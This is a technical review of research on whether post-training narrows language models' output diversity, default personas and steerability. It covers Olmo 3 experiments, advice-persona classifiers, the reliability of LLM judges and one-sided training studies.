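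Lexical diversity often rose while the replies converged in meaning. For Think's stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only lexical diversity would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied. Part of the rise may come from the base model's tendency to repeat itself, which leaves few distinct word sequences in its text.

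### Does the reasoning cause the loss?

The Think model reasons before it answers, which could itself make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty block, so that the model answered immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changes at inference time can't repair it.

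Their results for most tasks fit that account, but those for summaries do not:

| Semantic diversity of summaries | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Without reasoning, Think recovered most of the lost diversity on two of the three tasks, but its summaries became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, a judge model preferred Think's summary to the reference 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it, so some of the recovered diversity probably comes from varied mistakes.

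The experiment only removed the reasoning, so it doesn't support the broader conclusion that prompting can't help. Karouzos and colleagues did not try persona prompts, which *Persona Generators* shows can greatly widen the range of a post-trained model's answers.

### Losing wrong answers and losing different right ones

Output diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times and gets eight answers wrong and eight right, using three different methods among the right answers. If the trained model gives 16 right answers and still uses all three methods, it has lost only the mistakes. If all 16 answers use the same method, it has also stopped using two valid methods.

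Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed semantic diversity for all 16 replies (D_a) and again for the correct ones alone (D_c), provided there were at least two. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

(fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a)

On GSM8K, D_a fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, and D_c fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The falls are 0.121 and 0.085, so about 70% of the loss remains after excluding mistakes. The paper's overall shares vary widely between tasks:

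| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The comparison probably understates the narrowing in maths. D_c counts a problem only if the model solves it at least twice, so the base model's score leaves out many hard problems, which may allow more varied solutions. The Vendi Score for correct GSM8K answers also fell, from 1.7 for the base model to 1.3 for Think, even though Think had about 15 correct answers per problem and the base model about 8.5. More answers tend to raise the score, so the gap would probably be larger if both models had the same number.

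Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93%, because Think's 16 answers to a question were nearly always the same.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely affects diversity, because most RL-Zero models had barely learned anything that these tests measure. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, about the same as the base model's. One version with extra training in programming solved 66% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved fewer than 20%. Its overall diversity on HumanEval was slightly higher than the base model's, but the average distance between its correct programs was 42% smaller. The programs' structure was almost as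 varied as the base model's, so the evidence of narrowing is mixed even for this version.

Stories have no correct answers to filter by, so a judge model compared them instead. It preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, even though the Vendi Score for stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. So some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost was probably incoherent or irrelevant text, but nobody has measured how much.

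### Why this is indirect evidence about personas

None of the 15 tasks assigned the model a character, so the results describe default behaviour. They can't show whether Think or Instruct would play fewer characters on request.

Even for default behaviour, the number of different answers can be a poor guide to the number of personas. A judge and a drummer should give the same answer to an arithmetic question, so a model could play both and still score close to 1. A model playing a single persona could also write 16 different stories. Averaging over 15 tasks makes the problem worse, because seven of them are maths, programming or factual questions, where persona should have little effect on the answer.

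PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, is the most relevant task because different characters would often disagree about these topics. The Vendi Score on PRISM fell from 4.6 for the base model to 1.6 for both Think and Instruct. This drop is consistent with a single character coming to dominate, but a standard format for answering sensitive questions could also cause it.

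On PRISM, the logical measure was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's replies contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's, even though their embeddings were very similar. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing several viewpoints or just being inconsistent. They note that their measures detect a narrower spread of replies but not which perspectives have disappeared. A high or low score therefore doesn't show whether a model has kept the viewpoints that matter.

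### Training on a known number of personas

A more direct test is to train a model on text with a known number of personas and count how many appear in its output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of a wider study of SFT.

Their account of a reply resembles the mixture formula of Kang and colleagues, but z is now the content, such as a topic, a setting and a mood, instead of the speaker. For a prompt x, the probability of a reply y is

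P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz

Here R is the distribution of content, not a reward, and Q is how the model turns content into text. Developers want SFT to improve Q, but SFT examples usually cover a narrower range of content than the pre-training text, and ordinary SFT teaches the model that narrower range too.

The proposed remedy is annotation-anchored training. During pre-training, short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" precede each passage, so the model learns to predict tags as well as text. The SFT examples also have tags, but errors in predicting them almost never count towards the loss, so the model's range of tags stays close to what it learned in pre-training. The finished model writes its own tags and then a reply that fits them.

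For the persona test, Springer and colleagues used SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the voices of different authors. They made three training sets of about 200,000 stories each, with 8, 12 or 23 personas in equal proportions. The 8-persona set included a hopeless romantic, a father and a powerful leader. The 23-persona set also had a pedant, a poet, a rebellious author and a cruel person.

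Models with 2.5 billion parameters were trained on each set and then wrote new stories, and a judge model labeled the persona behind each story. With standard SFT, the entropy of the personas in the output rose and fell with that of the training set. With annotation-anchored training, it stayed nearly the same whichever set the model was trained on.

This is good evidence that the personas in SFT data influence which personas a model adopts by default. It also supports the explanation that Think lost so much diversity because its examples came from only two models. The judge's errors probably don't explain the result, since the same judge detected the differences between the standard models.

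However, the test was narrow. The models were small, the personas were writers of children's-style stories, and the experiment did not include DPO or reinforcement learning. It also measured only the personas that appeared without being requested. A model trained on the set of eight might still write as a poet if asked.

Another result from the same study suggests that a model can retain variety that its usual replies don't reveal. Springer and colleagues had models write stories that began "Once upon a time" and averaged the entropy of eight features, including genre, location and the main character's name:

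| 2.5-billion-parameter model | Entropy of stories |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 8.56 |
| After standard SFT | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 8.30 |
| The same anchored model, without writing tags first | 7.01 |

The last two rows come from the same weights. Without the tags, the anchored model's stories were almost as uniform as the standard model's, although it could still produce nearly the full range. So a model whose ordinary replies lack diversity may still be able to give diverse ones.

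This model had learned to use tags throughout pre-training, so ordinary models may not have as much hidden variety. When Springer and colleagues introduced the tags only at the SFT stage, diversity stayed close to that of standard SFT. They also tested released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models, and found that asking for several different stories at once usually increased variety but never restored it to the base model's level. The gap was wider for larger models, which had more varied base versions and generally less varied chat versions.

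## Counting advice personas with a classifier across Olmo 3 checkpoints

To find out which personas disappear during post-training, a researcher has to label the persona in each reply. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, built a persona classifier for advice and applied it to four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The measured number of personas fell during post-training with one judge model but rose with two others.

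### Two scores and five classes

The judge reads a request for advice and a reply, and gives the reply two scores. H measures emotional tone, from −1 (hard to hear) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (soothing). E measures how far the reply helps the person see their situation clearly and make their own decisions, from −2 (such as validating a delusion) through 0 (purely practical help) to +2 (engaging with the person's values and responsibility).

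A fixed rule assigns each of the 15 possible pairs of scores to one of five classes. The example replies below are invented responses to someone who has gambled away their savings and wants to borrow from a friend to win them back.

| Class | Tone (H) | Depth (E) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healer | Warm | Positive | "That sounds frightening. Who could help you tell your partner?" |
| Stoic | Challenging | Positive | "You'd be asking your friend to fund the habit that ruined you." |
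| Technician | Neutral | Neutral | "Ask your bank to block gambling payments." |
| Enabler | Warm | Negative | "You're due some luck. It will work out." |
| Doomer | Challenging | Negative | "You'll lose that too. People like you never stop." |

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these classes describe the stance of a single reply more than a lasting character. A good doctor might be a Healer with one patient and a Stoic with the next. The classifier can therefore miss differences between characters who take the same stance and count one flexible character as several.

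Kumar and colleagues summarise the labels with the effective number of order 1, which can range from 1 to 5 with five labels. For the base checkpoint, the judge GPT-5.4-nano labelled 26.9% of replies Healer, 0.8% Stoic, 21.8% Technician, 40.8% Enabler and 9.7% Doomer. The values of −p log p, where p is each label's share of replies, are 0.353, 0.039, 0.332, 0.366 and 0.226. They add up to 1.316, so the effective number is exp(1.316), or 3.73.

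### People and frontier models

Kumar and colleagues first collected 1,281 posts from 13 advice forums on Reddit and the top-rated reply to each. The stance of these replies varied with the subject. About 90% of replies about domestic violence were in the Healer class, compared with under 10% on "Am I the Asshole?" posts where readers had decided that the poster was at fault.

Three leading models from late 2025 then answered the same posts, with a short instruction that named no persona. In the paper's first version, 99.8% of GPT-5.1's replies were in the Healer class, as were 94.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 89.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. In the revised version, the models' effective numbers are between 1.01 and 1.45, compared with 3.87 for the human replies. The models also hardly adapted to the subject, since their share of other stances stayed near zero in almost every forum.

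The human figure covers replies written by different people, any one of whom might have a much narrower range. It also isn't a standard of good advice. In the first version, the judge classified 21.6% of the top-rated human replies as Doomer, and Kumar and colleagues note that upvotes sometimes reward cruelty.

### Olmo 3 under three judges

For the checkpoint comparison, they added posts from other advice sites and tested each checkpoint on the same 1,652 situations. The first version of the paper used only GPT-5.4-nano and concluded that post-training greatly reduces the range of personas. The revised version adds two judges with downloadable weights, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen3.5-27B, and describes the decline as dependent on the judge. Each cell gives the effective number of personas, with the Healer share in brackets:

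| | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.73 (27%) | 2.48 (4%) | 2.72 (6%) |
| After SFT | 2.35 (70%) | 2.81 (27%) | 2.79 (25%) |
| After DPO | 2.10 (78%) | 2.99 (43%) | 3.01 (46%) |
| Final Instruct model | 2.33 (74%) | 3.01 (37%) | 3.05 (40%) |
| Human replies | 4.08 (42%) | 4.47 (27%) | 4.70 (29%) |

Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, because the 95% confidence intervals for the base and final models don't overlap under any of the judges. But under all three judges, the Healer share rose and the final model has a narrower range than the human replies.

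The count can rise under one judge and fall under another because an effective number is highest when the classes are equally common. Under all three judges, replies shifted from Enabler to Healer. Gemma labeled 72.4% of the base model's replies Enabler and 4.4% Healer, so the shift made the two classes more equal (46.9% and 37.2%). GPT-5.4-nano labeled 40.8% of the base model's replies Enabler and 26.9% Healer, so the shift made the classes less equal (15.1% and 74.0%).

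### Where the judges disagree

GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma gave the same label to only 47.0% of the human replies. Given how often each model used each label, they would agree on about 21% by chance.

Most of the disagreement between GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma seems to be about depth. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 12.0% of the human replies Stoic and 26.3% Doomer, while Gemma labelled 33.2% Stoic and 8.7% Doomer. The totals for these two challenging classes are close, at 38.3% and 41.9%.

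The same pattern appears in replies to a single post, in which a man asks if he is wrong for taking fatty food away from his wife, who has had her gallbladder removed. Kumar and colleagues print 16 replies from differently trained or prompted versions of Olmo, with labels from Gemma and Qwen. The two labels differ for six replies, and in five of those they share a tone and differ only in depth. For example, the original model's reply called his concern for her health commendable, and Gemma labelled it Enabler while Qwen labelled it Healer.

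If the judges mostly agree on tone, merging the classes that share a tone should bring their results together. The next table does this for the base and final models:

| | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm (Healer or Enabler) | 67.7% → 89.1% | 76.8% → 84.1% | 70.1% → 80.6% |
| Neutral (Technician) | 21.8% → 7.3% | 15.5% → 12.8% | 21.7% → 17.9% |
| Challenging (Stoic or Doomer) | 10.5% → 3.7% | 7.8% → 3.0% | 8.2% → 1.6% |
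| Effective number of tones | 2.3 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 2.2 → 1.7 |

When the five classes are merged into three, the count falls from the base model to the final model according to every judge. The final model is more uniformly warm than the base model, and the judges disagree about whether its warmth is helpful or merely placating. This is better evidence of narrowing than the original count, although the classes to merge were chosen after it was known where the judges disagreed.

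Depth is probably harder to judge because the scale mixes stance with quality. The scoring instructions give −1 for orders without insight, such as "Just leave him now", and −2 for stating facts about other people without evidence. A base model that invents details could therefore be classed as an Enabler or Doomer because it is inaccurate, whatever character it is playing. Gemma and Qwen may be stricter about such errors.

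Activations give some independent support for the classes. Kumar and colleagues ran the human replies through Olmo and compared its activations with directions for 275 roles, which they built with the method of Lu and colleagues. Technician replies were associated with "mathematician" and "statistician", as one would expect, but the roles most associated with Healer replies included "hybrid" and "ecosystem". When they regrouped the replies by Gemma's labels, Stoic and Doomer each kept three of their top five roles, while Healer kept one and Enabler none. The distinction between the two warm classes, Healer and Enabler, is again the least reliable.

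### Different prompts for base and chat models

Kumar and colleagues gave the base checkpoint plain text to continue, with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". The later checkpoints got their usual chat format, in which special markers show who is speaking. The differences between the base and later checkpoints therefore include the effect of the format, as in Kang and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models.

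That effect can be large. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same nine tasks, both in the full chat format and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied replies in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Qwen2.5-7B completed short stories from one collection, the average distance between its replies was 0.179 with the chat format and 0.370 without it. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant", with no special markers, reduced variety.

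The chat format probably makes the later Olmo checkpoints look narrower relative to the base model. If so, it exaggerates the fall under GPT-5.4-nano and hides part of the rise under the other two judges. The effect's size is unknown, because Yun and colleagues measured variety of meaning and topic, which may change more than stance does. Running the chat checkpoints in both formats would give an estimate of its size.

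The three chat checkpoints had the same format, so comparisons among them avoid this problem. Between SFT and DPO, the Healer share rose by 8 points under GPT-5.4-nano, 16 under Gemma and 22 under Qwen. This is the study's clearest evidence that a training stage changed the default persona.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* had the same difficulty with the same base model. It had the base model continue a third-person description of a character called Alex, but tested the chat models in their own format. This difference matters less there because the main measure compares each model with and without steering.

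### Restoring the count

Kumar and colleagues tried to widen the final model's range of personas by fine-tuning it on 6,610 human replies. With GPT-5.4-nano as the classifier, the persona count rose from 2.33 to 4.22, slightly above the human figure. It also rose with Gemma, from 3.01 to 4.13, but barely changed with Qwen (3.05 to 3.22).

In a blind test, 178 people with experience of giving advice compared replies to four posts each and preferred the original model. They ranked the imitation model, and two variants that also learned to write a plan or an interpretation of the post before replying, above the original only 23% to 26% of the time. This held both for what the advice-seeker would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term. On 7-point scales, the basic imitation model scored 1.94 points lower than the original for tone and 1.20 points higher for potential harm.

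The raters may have been reacting to poor writing rather than to the wider range of stances. On the 199 posts where the human reply was Stoic, the imitation model gave a Doomer reply 127 times, so it had learned to be harsh more than to challenge constructively. The training also lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by 18 percentage points, which suggests that it damaged the model's abilities more generally.

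A later experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained Olmo on its own replies, many written with guidance based on the human reply, and then rewarded it for advice that a judge model rated highly. On posts where Gemma judged that good advice required pushback, the share of replies that clearly pushed back rose from 13.5% to 51.0%. A second group of 159 raters liked this model about as much as the original for immediate preference and slightly more for longer-term help, so a model can apparently challenge people more often without putting raters off.

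Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the original model could give constructive challenge if prompted. They sampled 64 replies per post and calculated the chance that a random K of them would include at least one with the desired stance:

Hit@K = 1 − C(64 − c, K) / C(64, K)

Here c is the number of replies with that stance, and C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. If 4 of the 64 replies are Stoic, for example, Hit@6 is 33%.

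On 77 posts where the human reply was challenging, Hit@6 for a Stoic reply averaged 7.9% with the ordinary prompt. It rose to 21.7% when the prompt described the tone and depth of the human reply, and to 23.1% when it included an interpretation of the post reconstructed from that reply. With Gemma's labels, which picked out a different set of posts, Hit@6 rose from 13.9% to 29.1% and 38.4%, respectively. Counting personas with only the ordinary prompt therefore understates what the model can do.

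The guidance also did not match the test on 48 of the 77 posts. The human reply to those posts was a Doomer reply, so the prompt described a Doomer's stance, but the test counted only Stoic replies as successes. On the other 29 posts, describing the human reply's stance raised Hit@6 from 14.9% to 31.9%. This guidance requires a human reply, so it is not available for a new post. In the first version of the paper, a general instruction to work out the right stance before answering had the opposite effect, raising the Healer share from 74.0% to 87.6% and lowering the count to 1.65.

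### Checks for a persona classifier

The most basic check is to compare the judge's labels with people's. *PersonaEval* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested were worse than people at identifying which role was speaking. Kumar and colleagues compared their judges' labels with only one author's, so they couldn't measure how much people disagree with one another.

Human labels also make it possible to correct a judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a reply is a Healer reply:

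true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

p is the share the judge labels Healer, q₁ is the chance that it recognises a real Healer reply, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects a reply of another kind. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, an observed share of 40% corresponds to a true share of 17%, and 70% corresponds to 67%. An apparent rise of 30 points would really be 50. In one of their examples with these error rates, about 200 human-labelled items were enough to estimate the true share to within about 5 points either way. They also describe an extension to more than two classes.

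The correction can backfire if the judge's error rates differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions and found that using the same error rates for both could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

The same thing could easily happen with checkpoints. Suppose 40% of replies are Healer replies both before and after post-training. In the base model's untidy text, the judge correctly labels 60% of the Healer replies and mislabels 10% of the others as Healer. For the chat model, those rates are 90% and 30%. The observed share would rise from 30% to 54% even though the true share stayed at 40%. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own human-labelled sample.

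Using several judges is cheaper and would have been enough to cast doubt on the first version's conclusion. But agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since they may share a bias, such as a preference for polished text. Judges also tend to agree more when they compare two replies directly. In a test on 300 situations, Gemma and Qwen judged which of two replies was closer to the human reply. They agreed 88% of the time when they compared both replies with it directly, and 75% when they scored each reply separately.

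The same judge should score both the model and the human reference. Gemma labels 37% of the final model's replies as Healer, compared with 27% of human replies, so by its labels the model is a Healer more often than people are. Comparing Gemma's 37% for the model with GPT-5.4-nano's 42% for people would give the opposite result.

Finally, a classifier needs a class for replies that fit none of the others. The five advice classes don't include one, so even an irrelevant reply counts as one of the five personas. Suppose a model has only one persona, the Healer, which it plays in 80% of its replies, and it writes nonsense in the rest. If the judge spreads the nonsense evenly over the other four classes, the effective number of personas is 2.18 instead of 1. Base models are the most likely to produce nonsense, so this error would exaggerate the loss of personas in post-training. *Tracing Persona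 Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* avoids the error when extracting its directions by having the judge score coherence separately and discarding replies below a threshold. A persona count could use the same filter, as long as the number of replies discarded at each checkpoint is also reported.

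## Whether trained models can still play other viewpoints on request

Most of the Olmo 3 results describe default behaviour, and a narrower default does not necessarily mean the model can express fewer viewpoints when prompted. An assistant might suggest meat dishes by default and still switch to vegan recipes when a user mentions being vegan.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls the two problems default collapse and steerability loss. Default collapse means that a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss is a decline in in-context steerability, which is how faithfully a model takes up a perspective that the prompt specifies. The cooking assistant has a narrow default but has lost no steerability.

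Findings differ on whether post-training reduces steerability, partly because studies use different kinds of prompts to elicit viewpoints. Some prompts state an opinion, while others only name a social group, so the model has to infer the group's opinions.

### Easier to steer but narrower in portrayal

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave seven post-trained models personas that combined a social group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. For each persona, a model wrote 50 statements, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each one supported. They defined steerability as the share of statements on the requested side. For each persona, they also computed the semantic diversity (average cosine distance) of the statements on that side.

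Six of the models came from the same base model, Llama 2:

| Post-training | Steerability | Semantic diversity, 7B | Semantic diversity, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT (Tulu 2) | 81.1% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| DPO (Tulu 2) | 87.8% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF (Llama 2-Chat) | 90.3% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

The models with preference training argued for the requested side more reliably, but their statements were more alike. The comparison within Tulu 2 is cleaner because Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on different data. In Tulu 2, DPO raised steerability and lowered diversity by 17% in the small model and 11% in the large one.

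The models had more trouble with incongruous personas, whose opinion is less likely given their group, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Steerability towards political personas averaged 92.5% when the opinion was typical of the group and 75.9% when it was not. Such people are common in the survey that Liu and colleagues used, where 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer open models still tend to fall back on the typical opinion.

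Liu and colleagues also asked each model the original survey questions without a persona, and the side it chose poorly predicted which side it could argue more reliably. The two matched in only 51.5% of cases, close to chance. But many of the steerability scores were close to 100%, which left little difference to predict.

The study shows that preference training can improve on SFT at following a stated opinion. It included no base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training as a whole adds or removes viewpoints.

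### Variation within and between simulated people

Liu and colleagues measured how much replies varied for a single persona. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared this variation with the variation between personas. They tested five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had preference training, which they call alignment.

In the first task, each of 150 simulated people named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and did so twice. For a given word, ΔE_internal is the perceptual distance between one person's two colours, and ΔE_population is the average distance between colours from different people. The index for a word is

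d = (1/S) Σₛ |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population(s)| / √2

where S is the number of people. If someone picks two yellows for "optimism" that are 10 units apart, and other people's choices are on average 40 units away, that person contributes 30/√2, or 21.2. The index is meant to be low when everyone draws from the same mix of associations, because a person's second answer is then about as far from the first as a stranger's answer would be.

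Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Models with preference training generally scored no higher than their counterparts without it. The main exception was the Gemma pair at a higher temperature.

Random answering can also raise the index, because the index takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging. If everyone picks red or blue by coin toss, and the two colours are 100 units apart, each person's two answers are 0 or 100 apart, the distance to other people's answers averages 50, and the index is 35.4. That is more than twice the human score, although nobody has a stable association. Noise could therefore explain part of the advantage of the models without preference training. Consistent with this, Murthy and colleagues found that unrelated or scrambled sentences in the prompt increased diversity more than persona descriptions did.

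The second task handles noise better. Simulated people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and a statistical model estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored far lower, and preference training lowered the score by a further 0.08 on average. Yet two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people did, because the simulated people's disagreements were mostly random rather than between groups with coherent views.

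These results provide little evidence about base models. The only one in the study, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it from both tasks. Two of the other four model pairs also differ in more than preference training. In the Gemma pair, for example, Google fine-tuned one model and Hugging Face fine-tuned the other.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and measured steerability during training. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions based on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism, and another from tolerance of uncertainty to a preference for structure. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a dimension, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving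 it open.

They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, which makes 12 runs per model and method. All tests used questions that were absent from training, including every question about work and family. At each checkpoint they took three measurements:

- **Default choice** is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
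- **Steerability** is the share on which it picks the requested side under both of two instructions, one for each side.
- **Recognition** is the share on which it correctly identifies which answer expresses each side.

The models also answered in their own words, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 before SFT, after it, and after a further round of training described below:

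| | Start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default choice of the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Own words, no instruction (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Own words, with an instruction (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability fell to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training updates. The effect carried over to unfamiliar subjects. On questions about work and family, the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time and had a steerability of about 1%.

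A model that flipped a coin would score 25% on steerability and recognition, because it has to be right for both sides. The final scores are well below that, so the models gave the trained side's answer whatever the prompt asked. They may have lost the ability to tell the two sides apart, or learned to pick one kind of option in any two-option question.

The models' free-text answers suggest that habit explains much of the fall. When the models were asked for the untrained side, the average rating of these answers fell from 6.28 to 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314, then ended at 5.12. By update 1,314 the models almost never chose the untrained side's option when asked to take that side, but their free-text answers still leaned slightly towards it. Measured from the neutral point of 4, they had lost about half of their original steerability in free text, compared with nearly all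 of it in the two-option test. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-text steerability stayed high for most of training and declined only at the last two checkpoints.

### Same default, different steerability

The DPO runs are the clearest evidence that default collapse and steerability loss are separate. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with several values of β (a larger β again means a weaker KL penalty). At every value, the trained model almost always chose the trained side by default. But steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. These models would have looked equally narrow on a test of default answers alone.

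RLHF on Llama 3.1 produced a less orderly result. Stronger pressure moved the default further, as the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty predicts. The rating of uninstructed answers rose from 4.42 at β = 5 to 6.16 at β = 1,000. But steerability in free text ended lower at β = 10, where the default had moved little, than at β = 1,000 (4.31 versus 5.38). The models trained at β = 10 also gave many malformed answers, so some of the loss probably comes from general damage to the model rather than from its preference for one side.

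Llama usually chose the majority's side even when the training answers were mixed. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on 25% of the training questions, the reward model still favoured the majority's side on nearly every question, and at β = 1,000 Llama chose that side 93% of the time. With 45% of the answers reversed, Llama chose it 70% of the time.

### Recovery after training on recognition

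Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise the two sides. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the final Llama models further, using only questions about which answer expresses a given viewpoint. Steerability recovered to above its starting level, while the default mostly stayed where the first training had put it (last column of the table).

Such a quick recovery on questions the model had not seen suggests that the one-sided training made the other viewpoint hard to reach but did not erase it. The recovery doesn't establish that poor recognition caused the steering failures. Dierking and colleagues note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so the later training may have taught the model to read such prompts carefully again. The recovered models also had problems. Seven of the 12 gave the two answer letters a combined next-token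 probability of less than 20%, and one model gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

A second experiment weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. It used 719 political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans hold opposite views. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Steerability fell less than it did on CDEval, where the large drop depended on a high starting point.

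### How artificial the training was

Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up is not meant to describe released models. Each run repeated a few hundred questions three times, always favoured the same side, and never rewarded the model for following an instruction to take the other side. Ordinary post-training combines many goals and usually includes practice in following instructions. The experiment shows that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but it does not measure how much of this training commercial models receive. The starting models also included GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a base model because it had already gone through OpenAI's post-training.

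A more ordinary kind of training had a much smaller effect. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, trained copies of one model on school maths problems and then scored how consistently each copy stayed in character on PersonaGym, a role-play test:

| Training | Role-play consistency |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 3.19 |
| SFT | 2.53 |
| SFT with persona prompts and answers in the persona's style | 3.31 |
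| RL | 3.06 |
| RL with persona prompts | 3.41 |

Ordinary RL lowered the scores only slightly, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. Adding a random persona to each maths prompt during training raised the scores instead, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. Whether post-training narrows the range of viewpoints a model can play on request may therefore depend heavily on whether the training prompts include personas.

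### Group differences before and after post-training

Evidence about released models requires a comparison with their base versions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for seven families of open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

One study used American survey questions with two possible answers, and groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering, and whether people live in a metropolitan area. Suppose regular churchgoers say yes to a question more often than people who never attend. A model recovers this difference if it gives yes a higher probability when the prompt describes a regular churchgoer than when it describes someone who never attends.

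To avoid testing models on differences that were only sampling noise, Zhou and colleagues split the respondents in half. They used one half to select 141 clear differences between groups and the other half to check their direction. The two halves agreed on 95% of them. The models did much worse:

| | Base | Post-trained | Change in points | Corrected interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.5% | 69.5% | +16.0 | 3.9 to 30.1 |
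| Tülu 3 | 53.5% | 61.0% | +7.4 | −1.1 to 17.1 |
| Mistral | 62.8% | 67.4% | +4.6 | −4.6 to 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.8% | 67.4% | +3.5 | −3.9 to 11.3 |
| Qwen3 | 69.9% | 69.5% | −0.4 | −10.0 to 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 62.8% | 61.0% | −1.8 | −10.8 to 7.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 60.3% | 56.7% | −3.5 | −12.8 to 5.1 |

Only Llama 3.1 changed significantly, and it improved. Tülu 3 starts from the same base model, so the difference between the first two rows comes from post-training, unless it is due to chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that post-training did not create the gap between models and people, because the base models were already far below 95%.

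This is good evidence against a large general loss, but the test could easily miss a moderate one. Guessing would score 50%, so a base model at 60% can fall only about ten points before it reaches chance, and the interval for Olmo 3 includes a fall of that size. The test also scores only the direction of a difference, so a model that turned every group into a caricature could get a perfect score.

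The prompts also differ from Dierking and colleagues' test because they name a group, such as married people, and require the model to know what that group tends to think. A model could fail because it lacks this knowledge, even if it can argue convincingly for any viewpoint stated in the prompt, and another could pass but still refuse to voice an unpopular opinion.

### Stronger reactions and exaggerated groups

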